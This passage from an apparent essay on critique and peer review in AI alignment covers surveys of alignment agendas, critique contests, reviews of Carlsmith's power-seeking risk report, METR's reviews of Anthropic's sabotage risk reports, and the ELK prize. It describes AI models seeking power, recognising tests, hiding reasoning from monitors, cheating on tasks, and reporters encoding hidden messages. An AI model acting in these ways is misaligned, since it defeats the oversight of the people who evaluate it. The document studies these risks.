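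In his newsletter summary, Shah pointed out that seven of the eleven proposals combine a recursive method, such as amplification or debate, with a technique for making the model more robust. Hubinger said that many of the options he had left out were further combinations of the same parts. The eleven verdicts are therefore much less independent than they appear.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* has also aged. It dates from May 2020 and gives GPT-2 as its example of a successful predictive model. Readers asked for a new edition every year. Hubinger had considered updating the text continuously but did not want to commit the time. He was more open to a yearly version if he had help, and he later added links to two newer proposals. In a later review reproduced with the survey, a reader calls for an official list of proposals with regular updates and commentary.

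### One question for a whole field

In 2021, Soares and Yudkowsky described a gap between how well an AI's abilities and its alignment carry over to new situations. Soares expects this gap to open suddenly, which he calls the *sharp left turn*. Like Yudkowsky, he compares it to human evolution, usually citing the invention of birth control. In his July 2022 survey, Soares mainly asked how each plan would keep an AI pointed at the intended goal through such a change. He concluded that hardly anyone was working on this problem.

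Christiano's research appears in both surveys. Soares discussed *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. It tackles a problem from the camera example, where the AI knows about the tampering but the raters do not. As Soares described it, developers train a second system, the reporter, alongside the AI. The reporter alerts them when the AI starts to consider deceiving them, and they remove the behaviour with further training.

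Soares had two objections. An AI might gain abilities outside ordinary training, as people gained technology through culture rather than genes. Further training might then be too slow or too weak to correct the AI. The AI might also start to use concepts the reporter cannot read. If the reporter did keep up, it would itself be a powerful system, and developers would need a separate reason to trust it.

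Christiano replied that the second objection seemed to be only that ELK might be unsolvable, which did not help him see why. He called the discussion "just too vague to be helpful", but accepted that Soares could fairly say the same about the centre's hopes. His own method was to write down specific algorithms and look for cases where they do the wrong thing.

Another researcher on the project said that Soares had misdescribed it. The researcher did not expect to be able to ask an AI whether it was being deceptive, because it might not know. They also saw ELK as one ingredient in a solution to outer alignment, while the sharp left turn was closer to an inner alignment problem. Hubinger's terms make this mismatch easy to explain. The mismatch doesn't answer Soares's worry, but it means he was criticising ELK for not solving a problem it wasn't meant to solve.

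Other researchers made similar corrections. A researcher who co-wrote a paper on truthful AI said that training an AI to be truthful was never meant to be a complete plan. A researcher on another project said that having the AI ask people for labels, which Soares had treated as central, was a minor part of the method. Wentworth denied that his main aim was to describe human values, which he said had come up only once, in a conversation. He said he was mostly studying how minds represent abstractions.

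Soares had anticipated some of this. He wrote the plans as speeches by imaginary versions of their authors, labelled one as possibly mischaracterised, and apologised for not consulting the authors more first. A commenter still objected that a critic should quote what people have published. LessWrong's moderators, however, featured the survey. One argued that if nobody criticised anyone else's agenda, many people could waste a lot of time.

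The replies also showed where much of the disagreement lay. Richard Ngo put about 20% on Soares's view. Another researcher said their plans did not address a sharp left turn because they thought it unlikely. A third disputed the comparison with evolution, arguing that much of human behaviour has carried over to a very different world, since people still tell stories, make friends and enjoy food as their distant ancestors did. This researcher added that AI developers can choose what their systems learn from, which evolution could not.

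Soares found that many plans assume abilities and alignment will develop together closely enough for training to correct mistakes. But most of his own verdicts also depend on one assumption, the sharp left turn. If it is unlikely, they lose their force, however well each one describes the plan it judges. His survey would have been more useful to readers who doubt the sharp left turn if he had also asked a question that did not depend on it.

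### A directory with few verdicts

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety mostly catalogues research agendas. Its entry *Natural abstractions* covers Wentworth's area and includes work from 2025. The editors name four researchers, estimate that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the agenda full time, and classify it as an attempt to handle the worst case. They also point to related fields and list papers and talks, including Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents*.

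The editors also provide a heading for critiques, but they do not judge whether the criticisms are right. The format makes it easy to find out who is working on what, and a bare list of names and papers is unlikely to misrepresent an argument. But a newcomer cannot learn from it whether a theorem supports what its author says about it, because checking that requires somebody to work through the mathematics.

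### Reading one agenda closely

Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan reviewed Wentworth's agenda in 2023. In *Natural Abstractions*, they separate two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that many minds learn to use similar abstractions. The second is a particular mathematical account of what those abstractions are, based on information repeated in many places. Evidence for the first would not show that the second is right.

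They also did some of the work they found missing. Lang and Chan each wrote a formal proof of one of Wentworth's results. Chan's was of the *telephone theorem*, which holds, roughly, that the only information to survive a long chain of interactions is information that each link passes on perfectly. The three then criticised the agenda's progress, its relevance to alignment and its research methods.

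Wentworth said he "basically" agreed that several key claims lacked theoretical support. His intuitions about physics had led him to assume that the information surviving over long distances would be simple enough to summarize briefly, like the temperature of a gas. Looking back, he thought he had been overexcited and that the assumption was arguably false in general.

Soares published his own review soon afterwards. He had hoped to write a fuller one and admitted that he had lowered his standards to finish it. But he had gone through the mathematics with Wentworth at length, including on a journey together that took about 36 hours. Three of his objections are specific enough to follow in detail.

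The simplest one concerns Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. In Soares's example, a stranger offers a market of two people, Alice and Bob, a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3. Alice refuses. The stranger then offers the reverse, and Bob refuses. If they had accepted both deals, each would have been $2 better off. Wentworth had taken this as a sign that markets pass up certain gains. Soares answered that two capable people would accept both deals and settle up between themselves, or sign a contract in advance. According to Soares, Wentworth seemed to change his mind during the conversation, but only after Soares had restated the abstract point using Alice and Bob.

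The second objection concerned a theorem about which facts survive when you repeatedly redraw parts of a system at random. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and you redraw one flip at a time, using the other flips to estimate the chance of heads. With infinitely many flips, changing one never alters the share of heads, so the bias survives. But if there are only a thousand flips, each change can shift the share by a tenth of a percentage point. Eventually the share can drift to any value, and the original bias is lost.

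Wentworth confirmed that his theorem needs infinitely many variables. Soares objected that the theorem was supposed to explain ordinary concepts such as "window", and the world contains only finitely many windows, though he did not think the theorem was false. An approximate version seems possible, because in the coin example the drift is slow when there are many flips. Soares also thought a repair was plausible, but he and Wentworth disagreed about how to find one.

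In the third objection, Soares pointed out that a theorem Wentworth was relying on assumes that a short summary of the data exists, but does not prove it. In a survey of people's heights, for example, the average and the spread can contain all the information in the data about the underlying bell curve. The theorem describes what follows when such a summary exists, and Wentworth had believed that one would exist whenever the unknown quantity was small.

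The Cauchy distribution, a standard example from statistics, supports him. It looks like a bell curve but produces far more extreme values. Its centre is a single number, yet no summary of fixed length can keep all the information about that centre as the number of measurements grows. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and that he had not been paying enough attention to it.

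These objections did not make Wentworth abandon the agenda. Most of them showed that his theorems proved less than he had claimed, without refuting the theorems themselves. Soares charitably suggested that Wentworth had only meant to present suggestive mathematics alongside his beliefs, but Wentworth rejected that interpretation when he read the draft. His later work with Lorell does address one of the complaints, since their theorems about natural latents can apply to just two observed variables and state how large the errors may be. It is unclear whether Soares's review prompted that change. The review also did not prevent a new error in their 2025 resampling proof.

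### Did Soares misread because he read too little?

The obvious objection to surveys is that nobody can study a dozen research programmes closely. Soares's two pieces seem to confirm this. He got Wentworth's main project wrong in the survey, but when he reconstructed Wentworth's argument about markets in the review, Wentworth said he never felt misrepresented in any important way.

But Soares says he studied Wentworth's work in 2022, the same year as the survey, so a lack of reading may not be the whole explanation. Wentworth also commented on a draft of the review, while the survey's imaginary speeches do not appear to have been checked this way. Such checks had already proved useful for Shah's and Ngo's summaries in 2021.

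A surveyor could therefore avoid some mistakes with little effort by sending each author the paragraph about their own work. This would probably have caught the error about what Wentworth was working on, but it would not have uncovered the gap about short summaries, which took detailed mathematical discussion to find.

### Contests for critics

AI-Plans.com lists alignment plans alongside critiques of them and divides the reading among many people. Its organisers have run contests in which critics choose a plan and judges score the critiques. The announcement of the September 2023 contest links to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*.

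The results of the December 2023 contest list 15 critiques of eight plans and papers. The organisers removed the critics' names before judging. The five judges were Soares, Ramana Kumar, Peter Park, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and an anonymous researcher at a major AI company. They could score accuracy and communication out of ten, though Soares usually gave a single rating. The organisers averaged whatever scores each entry received.

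This method made the outcome depend heavily on one judge. Soares never gave more than 5, and not every judge scored every entry. Leaving out his ratings changes the winner:

| Subject of the critique | Published average | Average without Soares |
|---|---|---|
| A method of learning from human preferences (first prize) | 7.50 | 7.81 |
| *Cyborgism* (second prize) | 6.90 | 7.38 |
| Weak models supervising stronger ones (third prize) | 6.29 | 7.00 |
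| Objectives that ignore selected effects of an AI's actions | 6.70 | 7.88 |
| Provably safe systems | 5.50 | 8.25 |

Even by the published averages, the third prize is odd, because the critique in the fourth row scored higher.

The judges disagreed about substance as well as strictness. The critique of provably safe systems was that a proof about an AI always depends on a simplified description of the world, and that a very capable AI might exploit the differences between that description and the real world. Segerie gave it 8.5 for accuracy and called it a good critique. Soares gave it 0. He thought the correct objection was that no provable statement about a powerful AI program would convince people that the program was safe. Park did not score it because one of the paper's authors was his mentor.

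Soares most often complained that the entries were too shallow. He wanted critics to ask how each method would hold up with far more capable AI and whether it would help to prevent a catastrophe. The judges also disagreed about the winning critique. Kumar gave it 9 for accuracy, while the anonymous judge gave it 5 and said that it contained several false or ungrounded claims along with much useful information. So giving each critic a single plan to read did not guarantee critiques that the judges considered deep, and a contestant who wanted to improve would have received conflicting advice.

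The critique of *Cyborgism*, a plan for people to use language models to extend their own thinking, came from the plan's own authors. Park called the critique very comprehensive. For the other seven plans, the published results show no author replies or revisions. Contestants had to persuade the judges, but the contest did not require authors to read the entries. When Christiano earlier offered a prize for objections to his own plan, iterated amplification, he read the entries himself.

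## What do invited reviewers find, and do authors act on it?

Unlike the contest critiques, an invited review goes to someone who expects it, though that person may still leave the text unchanged. Two sets of reviews are public in enough detail to show how the authors responded. Open Philanthropy collected reviews of a 2021 report on AI risk by Joe Carlsmith, one of its analysts. Since 2025, the AI developer Anthropic has shown several of its safety reports to an outside organisation, METR, for review.

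### Six premises and a dozen reviewers

Carlsmith's report, *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, is an argument about how likely a catastrophe is, not an alignment proposal, but it is useful here because the reviews, many of his replies and the numbers are public.

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith asked whether such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 and split the question into six premises. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

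1. **Timelines.** It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. **Incentives.** There are strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** Building systems that do not seek power against people's wishes is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures.** Deployed systems seek power in ways that cause at least a trillion dollars of damage.
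5. **Disempowerment.** Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power.
6. **Catastrophe.** That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy chose some reviewers because it expected them to disagree, in one direction or the other, and others to learn how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. Twelve reviews are public, two of them anonymous. An economist wrote another but declined to publish it in the same format. *Alignment report reviewer questions* told reviewers that Carlsmith would normally see their answers, so that he could improve the next version. It also asked for rough probabilities, because words like "plausible" can mean very different things.

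The philosopher David Thorstad's answer was 0.00002%. Nate Soares, who had also reviewed Wentworth's agenda, answered 77%, almost four million times as much. The method exaggerates differences between reviewers because it multiplies six probabilities together. Six probabilities of just under 8% would give Thorstad's answer, and six of about 96% would give Soares's.

The table shows where people disagreed by comparing Carlsmith's probability for each premise with those of Soares, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and a group of superforecasters who reviewed the report later.

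| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 90% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 30% | 69% | 0.2% |

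Lifland and Carlsmith gave the same probability for timelines. Most of the gap between their totals comes from alignment difficulty and disempowerment, where Lifland's probabilities are about twice as high.

### Does a long list of premises bias the answer?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% but thought Carlsmith's estimate of 5% was much too low. He blamed this partly on the method of multiplying six probabilities, which gives a fairly small number even when each one is high. Six premises at 80% give 26%, and six at 90% give 53%. Soares worried that people who try to look reasonably uncertain drift toward 50% on each premise, which gives about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, a range that includes Carlsmith's estimate.

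Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, but that is hard to do in practice. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each premise has a 90% chance of being true if AI is dangerous and a 30% chance if it is safe. Each premise considered alone then has a 60% chance, and multiplying six of those gives less than 5%. The right answer is 27%, because all six are likely to be true together if AI is dangerous. Once five premises have turned out to be true, AI is almost certainly dangerous, so the sixth should get about 90%.

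Soares noticed that he had made the same mistake. His 77% came from a three-premise version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix. When he quickly assigned probabilities to all six premises of the full argument, he got 69%, and he suspected that both figures were too low.

Lifland similarly objected that Carlsmith's premises describe how a catastrophe could happen, which encourages readers to picture one dangerous system and estimate its chances. Lifland thought the premises should also cover how humanity could reach a point where nobody deploys such a system. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one of them did would be 65%. A reader who pictures a typical developer may miss this.

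Carlsmith replied to Lifland that estimating the chance of a good future would involve too many other factors, such as the misuse of well-behaved AI and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that a situation in which nobody deploys dangerous systems was important and that his report could emphasise it more.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments do need many things to go right. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it makes sense to break the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. The skill is in working out how many separate parts an argument has and making explicit whatever connects them. He thought his own argument had at least two or three: advanced AI arrives, aligning it is hard, and people fail. He doubted that these premises were strongly connected, since how hard alignment is has little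 to do with how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond.

Soares objected that survival might also require several things to go right, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity had only a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith found the example helpful but said it assumed that survival needs all three, which is clearly not certain. For instance, people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

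Both are partly right. The number of premises should not matter to someone who conditions perfectly, so a good estimate needs a check on whether the person has done so. One check is to ask for the overall probability directly. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, was surprised that his answers for the individual premises multiplied to only 0.4%, because he would have guessed a couple of percent. His surprise fits Soares's theory, but it shows only that his two estimates did not match, and the direct guess could have been the wrong one.

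### What Carlsmith conceded

Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about what would happen after a serious accident. Soares thought few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so there might never be a warning. He expected people to waste any warning they got. The coronavirus pandemic had cost about $10 trillion, he wrote, and he was willing to bet that governments still would not ban risky research on viruses.

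Carlsmith found the pandemic example "fairly compelling", but he pointed to the strong reactions to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI killed 50 million people and everyone knew it, he expected research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough to prompt this response. But he did not think it would happen, because the AI would have to be dangerous enough to kill millions but too weak to kill everyone.

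The first half of Soares's argument had some effect. Carlsmith said he had been thinking about revising the fifth premise, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage might often be able to take over completely. Raising that premise's probability from 40% to Lifland's 80% would alone have doubled his estimate to about 10%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%, which is the direction Soares wanted. But AI also progressed quickly in those years, so the change does not show that Soares or any other reviewer persuaded him.

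The reviewer who completed *Alignment report reviewer questions* focused more on definitions. They found the report much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, but were unsure what counted as permanent disempowerment. They offered the test case of a future in which computer emulations of people hold all the power, even though nobody planned it. Carlsmith replied that he would tend to count emulated humans as human, and agreed that a takeover through trades everyone had accepted was "kind of an edge case".

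They also suggested defining the dangerous systems more simply, as ones that can accurately predict that certain actions would give them lasting power over their users. Carlsmith did not adopt this, because it would include a program that writes plans but has no objectives of its own. He was more receptive to the point that future AI might resemble a large company made of many parts. The danger might then come from how the parts interact, which would make much research on training individual models less relevant. He called this point important and useful.

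Reviewers also changed their minds. This reviewer said the report had changed their views most on why people might knowingly use misaligned systems.

Another exchange cleared up a misreading. Daniel Kokotajlo had argued that anyone who is 80% sure that a trillion times more computing power would be enough for dangerous AI should be at least 40% sure that a million times more would be. Carlsmith first took this as a rule for any starting probability, which would have been a much stronger claim. Once that was sorted out, he accepted something close to Kokotajlo's actual claim and said he would edit his reply. They also found that their forecasts for 2030 were 20% and 50%. Kokotajlo thought this difference hardly mattered for practical decisions, while Carlsmith thought it might matter a lot.

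### Superforecasters disagree in the other direction

Open Philanthropy later paid for a second round. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, recruited 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. They wrote reviews and made forecasts alone, then discussed them on a shared platform and made final forecasts in May 2023. Their survey included one new question, in which they read an explanation of Soares's objection and said whether their direct estimate differed from the product of their six answers. This question is the clearest practical change to come from the first round of reviews.

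*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median probability for all six premises together was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. The bias Soares described may explain part of this gap, but the product of medians can also differ from the median of products. Suppose three people give two premises 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%, while the median of the three people's own products is 9%.

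The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their medians for these multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. They were more optimistic than he was about what happens after deployment, giving disempowerment 5% where he gave 40%. They also gave only 40% to the last premise, which Carlsmith considered largely a question of ethics. Replacing that 40% with his 95% would raise the product of all their medians to only 0.5%.

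The superforecasters' answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. They gave 80% to Carlsmith's kind of AI being feasible by 2070, but only 40% to AGI by the same date. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6% if AGI arrived by 2070. The two definitions of AI are different, so these answers can be consistent, though Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions justified such a large gap.

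He did not change his view much. Few of the superforecasters' written arguments persuaded him, and he was unsure how much their record on shorter-term questions counted for a forecast about 2070. He had also already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than he did. But he accepted that the superforecasters' lower numbers should make him somewhat less worried, since higher ones would have made him more worried. He said he had become a little more sceptical of his own reasoning.

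Carlsmith's explanation is reasonable, but it gives readers little to check. He noted that superforecasters' advantage might lie in how much weight they give to familiar considerations. Such judgments are hard to put into a written argument, so a forecast is a poor substitute for a counterexample. It can show an author that others disagree without showing where he went wrong.

### METR reads Anthropic's safety case

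Everything Carlsmith's argument relied on was in his text or in work he cited. When a company argues that its own AI system is safe, much of the evidence is confidential, so a reviewer needs the company's permission to examine it.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do and studies the risks. In 2025 Anthropic asked it to review *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. *Sabotage risk* is the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in the report that this risk was very low but not fully negligible for the company's models. They described the report as practice for rules Anthropic might later impose on itself.

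Holden Karnofsky, who had criticized MIRI's plans in 2012 for lacking feedback loops, co-wrote the report. Evan Hubinger, who had surveyed the eleven proposals, co-wrote an internal review of the report, which Anthropic also published.

METR received unredacted drafts, the internal review and some of the data behind earlier safety tests. It also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account did not differ substantially.

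One question on the list led to a correction. A model like Claude Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and people can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Reading it is much less useful if training has rewarded the model for making its reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

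METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and a slightly newer version was low. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic addressed more issues than this drop suggests, because some of those in the published version were new.

The main disagreement was not resolved. Anthropic relied partly on the claim that the model could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR answered that avoiding certain thoughts, or noticing that a situation is a test, may not be a complex task. METR still considered a serious problem unlikely, mostly because Opus 4 was not very capable, a reason that will weaken as models improve.

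### What changed between two versions

The next review, of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, is easier to follow because METR published its assessments of the report before and after Anthropic revised it. METR (2026) recommends the earlier assessment to readers because it covers the report as METR first received it.

METR got Anthropic's sabotage risk report on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. According to the second version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the revision allowed METR to delete two significant issues and six minor ones.

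One of the deleted issues concerned the claim that Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. The original argument dealt mainly with reinforcement learning. In its first assessment, METR "mostly" agreed with the claim but objected that such goals might also come from earlier or later stages of training. After the revision, it agreed without that qualifier. The flaw was repairable by the definitions used here.

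METR's two major objections are in both versions. The first was that the model may have recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests, in which case its good behaviour during them means less. Outside testing had also found minor misbehaviour, including cheating on tasks, that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and METR thought there might be more. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence of how much the model could do by itself. Resolving either objection would have required new experiments, not just better wording, and Anthropic had less than a week between receiving the draft review and returning its revision.

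Reviewers dropped or softened some objections for reasons that readers cannot check. METR questioned whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded seeking power, but downgraded the issue from significant to minor after Anthropic privately sent more details about how it had scanned the tasks. Anthropic also told METR confidentially that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably made the model look better at carrying out hidden tasks than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

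### The survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 of its staff to show that Opus 4.6 could not do much by itself. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

METR pointed out in March that five respondents had first answered differently. Three had said it was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers to no only after Anthropic contacted them. METR rated this a minor issue because it did not know how much pressure those conversations had involved.

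The same survey was the main evidence in another Anthropic report, on whether AI could soon automate research. METR reviewed the relevant section that spring and obtained the questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations. One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no. The accurate result was fifteen negative answers and one missing answer. METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue.

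The survey's questions were a larger problem. The most sceptical answer was that replacement within three months was unlikely, with a chance below 50%. All sixteen people could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which would be alarming. The survey also stated that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a dangerous level of ability in or out, and one table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends more neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%.

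METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. Even without full automation, AI that ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction might speed up progress enormously.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but thought the evidence Anthropic gave was inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only source, but it also had its own test results, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use is sound for Opus 4.6, but reviewers can't have it before a model is released. A review that depends on it can correct a company's argument but comes too late to affect the release decision.

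METR again published two versions of its review. In the second, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the survey result, and so finds no remaining problem with how the report presents its evidence. METR published that version in May, while it was still expecting the correction, so readers have to check Anthropic's current text to see whether the fifth step of the feedback loop happened.

### Who invites the critic?

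Reviewers can also choose the work themselves. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* (2021), Shimi, Collman and Perret set out to review posts on the forum to learn what peer review for AI alignment would look like. A project like this can cover work that no funder has asked about, but authors who did not request a review have not promised to answer it.

| | Carlsmith's report | Anthropic's reports |
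|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers | His employer, then a forecasting company it paid | The developer |
| What they could see | The full argument | Unredacted reports, some internal evidence and answers to questions |
| What became public | Twelve reviews, many with replies, and the superforecasters' forecasts | METR's reviews, after Anthropic had checked them for confidential information |
| What changed | A later survey question, some clarifications and a possible revision to one premise | Several arguments and a statement about training |
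| What did not | Most of the disagreement about probabilities | The main objections to the tests and the survey |

METR got more definite changes than Carlsmith's reviewers did, most likely because it asked about facts that Anthropic could look up, such as how it had trained a model or what an employee had written. Carlsmith's reviewers mostly disputed how people and machines would behave decades later, so he could understand their objections and still have no way to find out who was right.

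METR was also less free to publish, because it had signed a confidentiality agreement and Anthropic could veto either of its 2026 reviews. Anthropic did not use the veto, and the only redaction was to one minor issue, which METR reworded to reveal less about the model's training. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove confidential details but not block a review.

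Even without a veto, a developer can avoid an awkward review by not asking for one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so when the report came out, and that it should at least do so next time.

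## How often does written review find real flaws?

METR listed the issues it found in Anthropic's reports, but nobody knows how many it missed. Nobody appears to have published a count of the flaws that readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have found or missed. Forum users have built tools that check posts with language models, but the trials they describe are small and mostly concern facts that a web search can settle, rather than whether an alignment argument works.

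We cannot calculate a detection rate from a list of known corrections. The rate is the number of flaws reviewers found divided by the number that existed, and the list includes only the flaws they found. Twenty corrections could be 20 out of 25 flaws or 20 out of 500. A list made in October 2025 would have omitted the error in Harms's CAST formula, because he withdrew the formula the following month.

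Known corrections also make reviewers look faster than they are, because an average of the delays leaves out every error that is still standing.

Three methods partly address this. Judges can try to break every proposal in a fixed set, or experimenters can plant a known number of errors in a text. When two reviewers list flaws independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed.

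### The ELK prize

The closest thing to a systematic record for alignment comes from a contest that Christiano's Alignment Research Center ran in early 2022. It offered prizes for ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the project Soares discussed in his survey.

The task builds on the camera problem. A *predictor* may predict video that still shows a diamond on its pedestal, while its internal state contains the information that a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The *reporter* has to read that state and answer questions truthfully. But a reporter can also do well by working out what a person watching the video would believe and giving that answer. The two kinds of reporter give the same answers whenever people can see what happened, so ordinary training cannot distinguish them and may favour the dishonest one if that one is simpler. Entrants had to propose a training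 method that would favour the honest one.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal would win at least $5,000 if it could handle every counterexample the centre had already described, even if it did not solve the whole problem. Breaking such a proposal would require a new counterexample. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea that was both new to the centre and either especially promising or breakable only with a new idea. If the judges posted a new counterexample in the comments during the contest, later entries had to handle it too.

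The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the totals. The centre received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. These are some of the ideas and the judges' answers to them:

| Training method | How a dishonest reporter could still win |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | Use the state as a source of random numbers and invent a world that fits the video |
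| Reward answers that help a second AI | Hide a coded message to the second AI in the answers |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little | Exploit a predictor that stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change to the state but a large one to the world |
| Penalise the reporter for reading many parts of the predictor | Find cases where it takes fewer parts to work out what a person would believe than what is true |
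| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Rely on a compressor that keeps only what a person would believe |

The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter for helping a second AI, for example by helping it guess what was going on inside the predictor. A true description of the room should be useful for that. But a reporter can phrase the same answer in many ways, and it can encode information in its choice of phrasing. Entrants tried to prevent this by removing information from the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. The judges then pointed out that the reporter could encode information in details that its other answers don't determine, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Even whether someone has tampered with the camera can be such a detail.

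Entries defeated by the first objection got an honourable mention, while those defeated only by the second got a prize, because the second objection depends on a more pessimistic assumption about the world.

How many proposals survived depends on which counterexamples you count. About one in six won a prize, which meant the judges thought they withstood every counterexample on the published list. This is not quite a survival rate, because people who submitted several proposals could not win a separate prize for each. The centre then described new counterexamples to the ideas behind at least 25 of the 29 winning entries it listed. It was unsure whether one of these counterexamples, the one to compression, could work with a feasible amount of computation. Its account covers about 90% of the submissions.

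Most of the proposals failed, but the contest made failure likely. The centre wanted a method that works in the worst case, so one coherent story of how a proposal could fail was enough to defeat it. The centre acknowledged that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". The judges had also already considered the approaches used in most entries. They wrote that they had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and no doubt some mistakes, which they did not have time to correct. The record is therefore good evidence that experienced breakers can defeat most new ideas on a problem they know well. It is little help in estimating how many flaws they overlook, because nobody had a complete list of flaws to check their findings against.

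### Reviewers with an answer key

Medical journals have tested reviewers on papers with known flaws. In a trial published in 1998, Fiona Godlee of the BMJ and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. They hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, and neither hiding names nor asking for signatures significantly changed that number.

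Smith (1997), then the journal's editor, reports in *Peer review* that no reviewer found more than five weaknesses and 16% found none. If every reviewer had the same 25% chance of spotting each weakness, only about 10% would have found none, so the reviewers probably differed in skill or in how hard they looked.

In a second, larger trial, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomised 607 BMJ reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. Over the course of the study, every reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors inserted. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the next two.

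Training helped a little at first. Both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group soon afterwards, but the benefit had disappeared six months later, according to a summary from ASAPbio, a non-profit concerned with scientific publishing. Most of the reviewers had been reviewing for a long time, as Smith (2006) pointed out in *Peer review*, so the trial doesn't show whether training would help newcomers more. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it "may slightly improve" the ability to detect errors.

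Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, where researchers assign patients to treatments in a way that is not truly random. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper found this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Any medical reviewer knows to check for it. Schroter and colleagues warned editors that reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context.

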